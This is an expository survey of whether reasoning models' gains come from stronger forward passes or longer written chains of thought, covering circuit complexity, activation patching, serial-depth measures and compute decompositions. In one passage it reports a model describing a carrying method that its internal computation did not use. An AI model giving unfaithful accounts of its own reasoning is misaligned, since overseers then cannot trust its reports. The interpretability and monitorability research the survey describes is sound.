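# Whether reasoning-model gains move computation from single forward passes into generated reasoning

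## What would it mean for computation to move into generated reasoning?

Reasoning models are large language models that write out a long stretch of working before they give an answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, or CoT, and it can run to thousands of words for a single competition problem. Developers make reasoning models by further training an existing language model, mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples.

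The large gains in mathematics and programming could come from the network doing more each time it runs, or from it doing much the same as before but running many more times, with intermediate results written down in between. Which explanation is closer to the truth matters to interpretability researchers, because most of their detailed findings concern the production of a single token.

### From one token to the next

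A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next. That computation, from input to prediction, is one forward pass. A sampling program draws one token according to the probabilities and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

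S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is the text so far, M is the network together with the sampling step, and ⊕ means "append". The question goes in as S_0. Everything the model writes afterwards, working and answer alike, comes out of the same loop.

During a forward pass, a fixed stack of layers updates a list of numbers at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer has attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for analysing such networks, describes how both read from the stream and write their results back to it. An attention head in layer 10 can read what layer 9 wrote at earlier positions, but not what layer 30 wrote there.

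*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that information can take at most L steps within a single pass through a network of L layers. A longer prompt makes the computation wider but not deeper. Extra depth comes only from tokens that the model writes and then reads back in, a limit that complexity theory makes precise. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) similarly explains that the output of a late layer can return to an early one only through written tokens.

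Engineers speed up generation by storing intermediate numbers from earlier positions in a key-value cache. Levy and colleagues point out that the cache holds nothing the network would not recompute from the tokens alone. They compare the network to a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word per interval. The person would write down results to pick up later, perhaps in a private shorthand, and might do several sums mentally for each number written. The analogy correctly captures the dependence on written text, but it understates how much unwritten work the later layers of each pass can use, whether the network recomputes that work or fetches it from the cache.

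Models can do useful computation without writing it out. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes tests of no-CoT accuracy, meaning accuracy when models must answer maths problems immediately, with no written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when a meaningless count from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describe such extra tokens as adding computational depth. That seems loose at best, because the count is the same whatever the model computes, so no result returns to the bottom layer. The extra positions let the model do more things in parallel.

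Text computes nothing on its own, so a reasoning model's computation still happens in forward passes. A forward pass produces each token of the chain of thought, and later passes read it. The claim that reasoning has "moved into the text" must therefore be about how many passes work on a problem, how much each has to do, and what information later passes receive as tokens.

### One multiplication, at once and in writing

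A model that must answer 47 × 68 at once has to produce 3196 in the passes that emit the answer. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) notes that most two-digit products take more than one token, so there may be several of these passes. The school method works from the right. 7 × 8 is 56, which gives the digit 6 and a carry of 5. Then 7 × 6 + 4 × 8 + 5 is 79, which gives the digit 9 and a carry of 7. Finally, 4 × 6 + 7 is 31. But a language model normally writes a number from the left, and the leading 3 depends on a carry from columns it has not written yet (4 × 6 alone would give a 2), so the pass that starts the answer must already have most of the calculation done.

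The model can calculate 47 × 68 by writing 47 × 60 = 2820, then 47 × 8 = 376, then 2820 + 376 = 3196. Each forward pass then has less to compute. The pass that starts the final number only has to add two numbers already in the text. The work can also be divided more finely. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) splits a one-digit by two-digit product into four steps, so that 8 × 47 becomes 8 × 4 = 32, 10 × 32 = 320, 8 × 7 = 56 and 320 + 56 = 376. These extra steps are unnecessary if the model can already compute 47 × 8 correctly in one pass.

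A transformer can also store the partial products in its activations. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication, first with written steps and then with more of the steps deleted at each stage, until only the question and answer remained. It reached 100% accuracy, while standard training on questions and answers alone stayed below 1%, even with 12 layers. In the two-layer model, they found that first-layer attention heads combined pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier token positions, where second-layer heads retrieved them. Whether a step appears in the written reasoning or in the activations therefore depends on training as well as on what the layers could in principle hold.

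Models also differ in how much arithmetic they can do without written reasoning. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, a Qwen model got half of its two-digit products right when answering directly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested in September 2026, scored 100% on 500 arithmetic problems with no written reasoning.

A written step may not show how the model's forward passes produced it. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another finding its last digit. When asked how it got 95, however, it describes carrying the 1. Researchers therefore distinguish whether written reasoning is load-bearing, meaning its content causally affects the answer, from whether it is faithful, meaning it correctly describes the computation behind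 the answer. An intermediate result such as 2820 is load-bearing if later passes use it, however the model produced it.

### What training adds to a base model

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token over a huge body of text, a step called pretraining. They then turn it into a reasoning model by having it attempt problems and rewarding whole attempts whose final answers pass a check. This second step is usually called reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards.

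*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents an early case. DeepSeek started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, sampled 16 attempts at each question and scored them with fixed rules, giving one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the working and answer in the right places. Training favoured attempts that scored above their group's average. The reward did not assess the reasoning itself. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, and its responses grew steadily longer. Accuracy and length both jumped when the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. This pattern suggests that longer reasoning helped, but training also changed the weights used in every forward pass, so the parallel rise cannot establish whether the gain came from the longer responses or the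 new weights.

A model can also be trained to reason with less compute through SFT (supervised fine-tuning) distillation, in which it learns to imitate reasoning written by another model, with no reward of its own. This can work better than RL on a small model. In DeepSeek's comparison, as reported in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size trained with RL scored 47.0%. Distilled models are also useful for research because they are public and small enough to study in detail. Bogdan and Macar, for instance, used two of them to develop their methods for analysing reasoning traces. However, the differences between a distilled model and its base come from imitation, so they may not appear in a model trained with RL.

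### Circuits and activation patching

To tell whether training changed the computation inside a forward pass, we need a way to describe that computation, and the usual unit is the circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. The nodes are components, such as attention heads, or features, which are recognisable units of what the activations represent. The edges are flows of information between the nodes. More loosely, a circuit is the set of parts that together do one identifiable job.

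Activation patching is a standard test for finding which parts of a model handle a given piece of information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component handles information about the landmark. They repeat this for the other components.

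Copying activations from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt shows which parts of the model are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows which parts are necessary to maintain it. The results can differ, for example when a backup component takes over from a disrupted one.

In a related intervention, Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and swapped the model's internal features for Texas with those for California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits of a sum, and patching one of them changes mainly that digit.

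Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such findings hold for the kind of prompt the researchers tested. The findings also usually concern how a model produces one token, whereas a chain of thought has thousands, each sampled with some randomness. Bogdan and Macar therefore treat whole sentences as the intermediate states, and measure a sentence's importance by rerunning the model 100 times from that point. When the intermediate state is a single written number, researchers can use a simpler form of patching and edit the text itself, for example by changing 2820 to 2720 and checking whether the answer becomes 3096.

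### Chaining, replacement and extension

Suppose a base model gets 47 × 68 wrong, and the model trained from it gets the answer right after a few lines of working. On the chaining reading, the forward passes work as they did before. The base model could already multiply 47 by 8 and add 376 to 2820, and training taught it to do such steps in sequence and keep going. On the replacement reading, different mechanisms now produce the answer. Perhaps the model has lost a circuit that went straight from the question to a guess at the product, and now relies on attention heads that look up earlier lines of working. On the extension reading, individual passes have become stronger, so the trained model needs only one line of working, or none, where the base model needed three.

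| Reading | No-CoT accuracy | Edits to the written text | Base model compared with its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining | About the same before and after training | The answer follows the edit | The same circuits do the same jobs; given the successor's working, the base model continues it about as well |
| Replacement | No firm prediction; it may fall if direct-answer circuits decay | The answer follows the edit, though perhaps not as the English would suggest | Circuits from the base model are missing or no longer necessary, and others do the work |
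| Extension | Rises | Weaker effect, since a pass can recover the right number from the question | Circuits are more accurate or cover more steps per pass; less text gives the same accuracy |

Editing a model's reasoning text is a good way to detect whether its answers depend on that text, but a poor way to explain why they do. When He and colleagues erased the chains of open reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is strong evidence against a pure extension reading for those models. It does not distinguish chaining from replacement, because the same paper's theorems about what a transformer can do without its chain hold regardless of how it was trained.

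No-CoT accuracy has a different weakness, which is that it also depends on the base model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra gets 77% of a set of competition problems right without generated reasoning, which indicates a strong forward pass. But a newer model may also have a better base, and only a comparison with that base could show how much reasoning training contributed.

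It is easy to overstate the evidence that training replaces one kind of computation with another. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that writing out a chain of thought activates different internal features from answering directly. This finding compares two ways of using a model. A base model prompted to work step by step might show the same difference, in which case training would have replaced nothing and only made the model work that way more often.

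The readings can also be true together, in different proportions for different models and tasks. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which a model working step by step was at the same time taking a shortcut from the question to the answer, and the two routes converged in later layers. They can even be mixed within one calculation. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows an attempt by the small model Qwen3-8B at 62 × 79 in a prescribed layout. The model got the partial products right, 558 and 4340, but gave the total as 4858. After RL, it wrote the same lines with the correct total, 4898. The number of steps had not changed, so longer chaining cannot explain the improvement. Unless the improvement was sampling luck, the passes that write the total had become better at adding the numbers that earlier passes had written out.

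Small improvements of that kind matter more as chains get longer. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, a hundred-step chain is correct about 37% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. A gain that shows up only in long written answers may therefore still come from a slightly better forward pass.

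## Which problems cannot be solved in a single forward pass?

Writing out partial products makes 47 × 68 easier, but a wide enough network of fixed depth could in principle multiply numbers of any length in one pass. Other problems appear to need more sequential steps as they get longer, eventually more than any fixed number of layers can provide. If so, a transformer can keep solving them only by writing down intermediate results. This argument comes from circuit complexity, which studies how much of a computation can happen in parallel.

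### Circuit depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, wired from inputs to an output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. Depth therefore measures how long the computation takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs arrive. For example, adding eight numbers two at a time takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one.

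Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, argue that circuits are a better framework for analyzing transformers than the older ranking of languages by grammars and automata. An automaton moves through one state after another, while a transformer does a fixed number of rounds of parallel work. Theorists usually keep the number of layers fixed and study how large and deep a circuit a problem requires as the input length n grows without limit. They normally allow only polynomial size, meaning at most some fixed power of n, because an exponentially large circuit could store the answer to every possible input.

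| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Is any input bit a 1? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which make counting possible | Is the number of 1s odd? Also multiplication |
| NC1 | Two inputs per gate, with depth growing as log n | The order of five objects after n rearrangements |
| P | Any step-by-step computation that takes polynomial time | Working out the output of a given circuit |

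Each class contains the ones above it. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, because no AC0 circuit can decide whether a long string has an odd number of 1s. Most computer scientists believe that TC0 is also smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved this, or even the weaker claim that TC0 is smaller than P.

### What written steps add

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved limits on what a constant-depth transformer can solve in a single forward pass. If every number in the network has a fixed number of bits, the transformer can solve only problems in AC0. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to store a position in the input, the limit rises to TC0. Earlier proofs of the TC0 limit assumed that the network adds long lists of numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Li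 and colleagues rounded after every addition, as real hardware does, but their TC0 proof covers only fixed-point numbers and leaves the floating-point case open.

They also proved that a transformer that writes T tokens before answering can compute any circuit with T gates. Their construction uses one token per gate. The position encoding, a set of numbers that marks each place in the sequence, also stores the type of the next gate and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, the feed-forward part computes the gate's output, and the model writes the result as its next token. Each written value is fed back into the bottom layer, so the circuit can be far deeper than the network.

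Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, obtained matching results using Turing machines instead of circuits. They showed that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens.

| Length of the written reasoning | Li and colleagues, fixed precision | Merrill and Sabharwal, precision growing as log n |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within AC0 | Within TC0 (from earlier work) |
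| About log n tokens | Still within AC0 | Within L, the problems solvable with memory that grows as log n |
| About n tokens | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve | The same |
| Polynomial in n | Every problem with polynomial-size circuits | Exactly P |

Very short chains add little because a parallel computation can try all of them. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of logarithmic length has about 10 tokens. If each token is binary, there are only 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit can check them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem for which a chain of logarithmic length would help.

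Proofs of what transformers cannot do rest on weaker assumptions than the constructions that show what they can do. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for imitating a Turing machine assumes attention that spreads equally over the positions it selects and cannot see the current position. It also assumes a form of layer normalisation that can act on a chosen part of the residual stream. Li and colleagues allowed a different set of weights for every input length. These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

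Writing out reasoning provably has an advantage at fixed precision, because AC0 does not contain everything in P. At logarithmic precision, the argument relies on the unproved belief that TC0 does not contain everything in P either.

He and colleagues looked at the chain itself. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it. Suppose a procedure of constant depth writes imitation chains, and let η be the average distance between the imitations and the model's own chains, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). They proved that

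accuracy of the model − ceiling of the task ≤ η

If a model scores 90% on a task with a ceiling of 30%, the imitations must be at least 0.6 away from the real chains. A useful chain on such a task must consist of steps that build on one another, over a number of rounds that grows with the input's length. So no training method can compress the reasoning into a fixed number of tokens for problems of every length without losing accuracy.

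### Keeping track of five objects

The standard example of a serial problem is finding the final order of five objects in a row after n rearrangements. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE, swapping 2 and 3 gives BCADE, swapping 1 and 5 gives ECADB, and swapping 3 and 4 gives ECDAB. A model that writes the current order after each rearrangement can do this easily, because each new line depends only on the previous line and the next instruction.

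A model that answers in a single forward pass can combine neighboring pairs of rearrangements in parallel, then combine the results in the same way until one remains. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 rearrangements take about 10 rounds. This halving is why the problem is in NC1. Some related problems need only a constant number of rounds. For example, the order of the numbers doesn't affect the remainder when their sum is divided by 7, so a network can count how often each number occurs. Rearrangements of four objects also break down into simpler parts that a network can handle by counting. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this breakdown fails.

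In 1986 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that constant-depth circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into a problem about five objects. A constant-depth solution to the five-object problem would therefore make every problem in NC1 solvable in constant depth. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most theorists believe, no transformer covered by the TC0 limit can solve the five-object problem for inputs of every length in one pass.

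Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out the partial results learned the task well. To test whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the correct partial result at each input position, without feeding those predictions back in. These models still failed on the five-object task, which suggests that they needed the partial results fed back in.

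He and colleagues measured how long a list of rearrangements a network can track in one pass. They used the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, and supervised the network at every position. Two layers could track a list of about 8 rearrangements, four layers about 30, and eight layers about 110. Each doubling of the layers made the list almost four times longer, which is possible because a layer can merge many pairs at once. If that trend continued, a 64-layer network could track more than 5,000 rearrangements in one pass. The theorem would still hold, since the network would fail on some longer list, but nothing in a mathematics competition requires tracking a list that long. The standard serial problem is therefore only weak evidence that large models need to write out steps for problems of ordinary length.

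### Putting a number on depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a way to calculate the serial depth of a particular model, which results about unlimited n do not provide. They treat the model as a circuit whose wires carry ordinary numbers. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or applies a smooth or piecewise smooth function to one number. The model's serial depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and has a size polynomial in the number of parameters.

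They then mark some points in the computation as interpretable, normally the input tokens and every token the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between such points. In a standard transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass, however many tokens the model writes, because the count restarts at each new token.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the circuit that the network's code already describes. Their algorithm starts at an interpretable point and works backwards, using the rule

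depth of a node = cost of its operation + greatest depth among its inputs

It stops whenever it reaches another interpretable point, which has depth 0. An operation on one or two numbers adds 1 to the depth. A sum of k numbers adds log2 k, rounded up, because the additions can form a tree.

They work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero (1). That makes 2.
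- In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies four values by weights at the same time (1), adds the four products (2) and applies a ReLU (1). That makes 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products (2). That makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

The same accounting gives bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The bound for the 1-billion-parameter version is 4370 + 8·log2 T, where T is the number of tokens in the context. This comes to 4,490 at the longest context that version supports. The bound for the 27-billion-parameter version is 11322 + 20·log2 T, which comes to 11,662 when T is about 128,000 and log2 T is rounded up to 17.

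Doubling the larger model's context adds only 20 levels of depth because few of the model's operations span the whole text. Of its 62 layers, 52 attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens, so a longer context does not change their depth. The other 10 attend to the whole text. Each adds up T numbers twice, once to make the attention weights sum to 1 and once to take the weighted average of the information at all positions. Doubling T adds one level to each tree of additions, so 10 layers with two sums each gain 20 levels. That is less than 0.2% of the total depth of 11,662, so filler tokens add almost no depth either.

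Most of the 11,662 comes from adding up long lists of products and normalising the results, so it is not a count of reasoning steps. The total also depends on the rules for counting. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as one gate and runs more operations in parallel. Under those rules, it calculated a bound of 1,954 for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, less than half of 4,490.

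Some depth is also of little use for reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run adds 100 to the model's depth score, for a total of 12,200. Redwood Research regards this high score as a flaw in the measure because each run takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters.

Comparisons between models under the same rules are more informative. Redwood Research found no depth above 17,000 among open models that reason in text. Depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, so Redwood estimates that it doubles only every three to four years. Redwood also cites OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI's models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so very little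 of that progress can have come from deeper forward passes. Later models may still make better use of the depth they have.

### Reasoning without tokens

Other architectures let a model take many steps in sequence without generating text. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next. A model that reasons in continuous vectors, such as Meta's COCONUT, feeds its final hidden state back into the bottom layer in place of a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived bounds for both, with L for the number of layers, D for the length of the activation vectors and T_cot for the number of continuous thoughts. The last column uses the sizes of Gemma 3 27B and omits constant factors, so only the rough ratios are meaningful.

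| Architecture | Bound on opaque serial depth | L = 62, D = 5,376, T = 128,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | O(L(log T + log D)) | 1,860 |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) | About 1.7 million |
| Transformer with continuous thoughts | O(L · T_cot · (log T + log D)) | About 1.9 million for 1,000 thoughts |

In the transformer, a hidden path can go through the layers only once. In the recurrent network, it can also move from token to token, which can add as many as T steps. With continuous thoughts, it can go through all the layers repeatedly, which multiplies the depth of a full pass by the number of thoughts.

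The recurrent bound is too pessimistic for some popular designs. Mamba and DeltaNet models usually run one token at a time, but an equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel, so Redwood Research considers them only moderately deeper than a transformer. Looped transformers send each token through the same layers several times, so their depth grows in proportion to the number of loops. The bound for continuous thoughts assumes that people cannot read the vectors, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is a judgement call. If researchers could reliably translate each vector into words, the depth count would restart at every thought.

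Models do not necessarily use this extra depth. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied CODI, which trains a model to replace its written steps with a fixed number of continuous thoughts. Their main model had three layers and six continuous thoughts. Each problem was a list of numbers. The model had to start with the first number and, at each hop, multiply the result by the next number, add 1 and take the remainder after division by 50. For 6, 9 and 4, the first hop gives 5 (the remainder from 55) and the second gives the answer, 21.

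On two-hop problems like this one, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result from the model's activations at all six thoughts. They then changed the second number and copied in activations from the original run. This restored the right answer every time when they copied at the marker just before the thoughts, about 80% of the time at the first thought, and never at the later thoughts. The last number in the list went straight to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate result. With three hops, both intermediate results appeared in the thoughts.

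From four hops onwards, the step-by-step pattern broke down and only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Giving the model up to 20 thoughts on a 31-hop problem did not make the earlier ones readable. The model could manage without them because arithmetic modulo 50 keeps discarding information. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge some results like this, so the answer depends mainly on the last few numbers. With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier merges results. The model's accuracy then dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable.

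Results from a three-layer model trained by one method are not enough to show that reasoning in vectors cannot sustain long calculations. The task is not even inherently serial, because a constant-depth circuit exists for any fixed modulus. He and colleagues also point out that a model with a fixed number of continuous thoughts stays in the same complexity class as a single pass, and leaves it only if that number grows with the problem. Liang and Pan's results do show that a model whose architecture has room for a sequence of steps may learn a shortcut instead. The other studies they review are similarly mixed, with one finding alternating phases of storage and computation and another finding shortcuts.

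### From theorems to benchmarks

The theorems cannot show that a particular competition problem needs written reasoning. They concern problems that can grow without limit, but every benchmark question has a fixed length, and for any fixed length some circuit of fixed depth gives the right answers. They show only that a given network without written reasoning will fail on a serial task once the task exceeds some length, which could be 10 steps or 10,000.

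Theorists also usually call a problem serial if no shallow circuit solves every instance, so a shallow circuit might still solve nearly all of them. He and colleagues distinguish tasks by their ceiling, the highest accuracy a shallow circuit can reach. On an average-case serial task, every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed share of inputs once they are long enough. On a maximally serial task, no shallow circuit does better than guessing. They classify the 60-arrangement version of the five-object task as maximally serial, with a ceiling of 1 in 60. This classification must also depend on TC0 being smaller than NC1, since otherwise a shallow circuit would solve every instance of the task. Nobody knows the ceilings of AIME or other mathematics benchmarks.

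A model's failure to solve a task without written reasoning is poor evidence that the task is serial, because trained models often miss shallow solutions that exist. He and colleagues gave small transformers a related task for which a perfect constant-depth circuit exists. At 128 elements, the models that answered at once got only a quarter of the answers right. They also gave the 60-arrangement task to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, describing it in words as a series of rotations of an object. With just four rotations, the largest model scored 62% when it could write and at most 3% when it could not. Without writing, it did equally badly on two versions that have shallow solutions. A model that size has enough layers for four steps, so the limit must be what it has learned to do in one pass.

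He and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to write only every k-th partial result, so each step had to combine k rearrangements. Accuracy stayed at the guessing rate unless the models wrote every result. The researchers take this as support for the view that a chain must grow with the input. But networks of the same depth had tracked about 30 rearrangements in one pass when supervised at every position. For small k, then, the obstacle was probably sparse supervision rather than too few layers.

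The length of a chain is an equally unreliable guide to how much serial work it contains. In *Time-for-Accuracy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the physicist Charles Bennett's concept of logical depth. An object is logically deep if a computer needs a long time to produce it from its shortest description. A random string is shallow because its shortest description is little more than the string itself, which is quick to copy out. Wang and colleagues use this concept to distinguish the length of an answer's description from the sequential work needed to derive the answer. They treat a limit of T written steps as a cap on that work. On tasks where they controlled the required depth, accuracy stayed flat while the limit was too low and rose as the limit approached the number of steps the task needed.

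Wang and colleagues delete reasoning steps and check whether the model still gets the answer, so that they count only the steps that matter. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy stayed almost perfect without the opening steps when the model only had to read the answer off the remaining text. Accuracy fell markedly when the model had to solve the problem again from the shortened text. The same step can therefore be redundant for finding an answer that is already in the text but necessary for working it out.

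## How much of the gain from reasoning training depends on longer output?

Reasoning training changes a model's weights and also makes it write far more before it answers. One way to separate the two effects is to compare models at equal output lengths. Nobody knows how much serial computation AIME problems require, but published scores and token counts give a rough idea of how much a model's accuracy depends on long output.

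### Ord's decomposition

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), made this comparison for Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The data came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs models on benchmarks and records how many tokens they write. The calculation has four steps:

1. Plot the reasoning model's accuracy against the logarithm of its average output length, with one point for each thinking budget.
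2. Draw a straight line through the points.
3. Read off the line's height at the length the base model writes. The distance from the base model's actual score up to the line is the gain at fixed length, which Ord calls the RL boost.
4. Follow the line from there to the longest setting. The rise is the gain from longer output.

In symbols, suppose the base model scores A_B with n_B tokens, and the line for the reasoning model is A_R(n) = a + b·log10 n. If the longest setting uses n_max tokens, then

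total gain = [A_R(n_B) − A_B] + b·log10(n_max / n_B)

On MATH level 5, a set of hard high-school competition problems, the first term is 6 percentage points and the second is 28. The longest outputs were about 30 times as long as the base model's, so accuracy rose by about 19 points for each tenfold increase in length. At that rate, doubling the output length would raise accuracy by about 6 points, the same amount as the first term.

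| Benchmark | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science, multiple choice) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for the AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The AIME split is the least certain. The base model scored close to zero, where a straight line cannot continue because scores can't be negative. A curve that flattens out there would attribute more of the gain to better performance at a fixed output length. Ord reports that the gain from longer output is still much larger with any reasonable S-shaped curve.

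The calculation also depends on knowing the base model, which Anthropic has not disclosed. Ord assumed it was the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6. If Anthropic started from a better model, some of the fixed-length gain came from that model, and RL contributed even less than the table indicates. A better base model could also have helped the trained model use long outputs, so the second column of gains may not be purely an effect of reasoning training either.

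### Why an earlier estimate was half and half

Anson Ho and Arden Berg had estimated a roughly even split from the same pair of models two months before Ord, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They measured the gain in pretraining compute instead of percentage points. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark accuracy, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score. They divided that amount by the base model's pretraining compute to get the "compute-equivalent gain". Their central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 10×, within a range from 1× to 100×.

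Ho and Berg split this gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. They attributed the improvement with thinking off to training and the rest to longer reasoning. Because the two contributions multiply, an even split of a 10× gain means about 3.2× from each.

Ho and Berg differ from Ord mainly in how they treat the version with thinking off. It still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, because it could show its working in the answer. At 19 points per tenfold increase in length, the extra tokens alone would add about 6 to 9 points on MATH level 5. Ho and Berg counted this as a gain from training, while noting the problem, and Ord counted it as a gain from length. The units also matter, because a given multiple of compute adds many more points in the middle of an S-shaped curve than near its ends.

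Ord's division is better suited to studying where computation happens, because a model can still reason in text when its thinking mode is off. But the division required Ord to extend the line to the left of every measured point, because no setting of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote as little as the base model.

### More training against more tokens

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published later in October 2025, Ord compares two graphs that OpenAI released with o1. Both show accuracy on the AIME as compute increases about 100-fold. Increasing inference compute, the computing done each time the model answers, raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. Increasing RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

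Accuracy therefore rose about half as fast with each tenfold increase in RL compute as with each tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord concluded that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the improvement from 100 times more inference compute. That figure is round, and a gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL compute implies a factor of about 4,000. In a later OpenAI graph, accuracy rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across o1 and o3, which implies a factor of about 7,000.

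Even the training graph may include gains from longer output, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew during RL and o1's may have too. Ord avoids this problem by comparing o1 and o3 at equal accuracy. With about ten times as much RL, o3 needed roughly a third as many tokens. Each token contributed more to the final score, either because the forward passes were stronger or because the model chose more useful things to write.

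In a reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agreed that RL gains come largely with longer outputs and that more RL does not seem to fit more steps into individual forward passes. It was less convinced by the 10,000× figure, which rests on slopes read from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its compute axis. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study of RL scaling, a newer method improved accuracy more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1.

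The objection about missing numbers is the weakest of these, because Ord's paper version of the article, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), includes a labelled copy of the chart that confirms the hundredfold range. The objection about algorithms is more serious, because a ratio measured on o1 and o3 may not hold for models trained differently.

### What shorter reasoning implies

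Epoch AI also pointed out that the number of tokens needed to reach a given score falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached a similar score with about 5 million.

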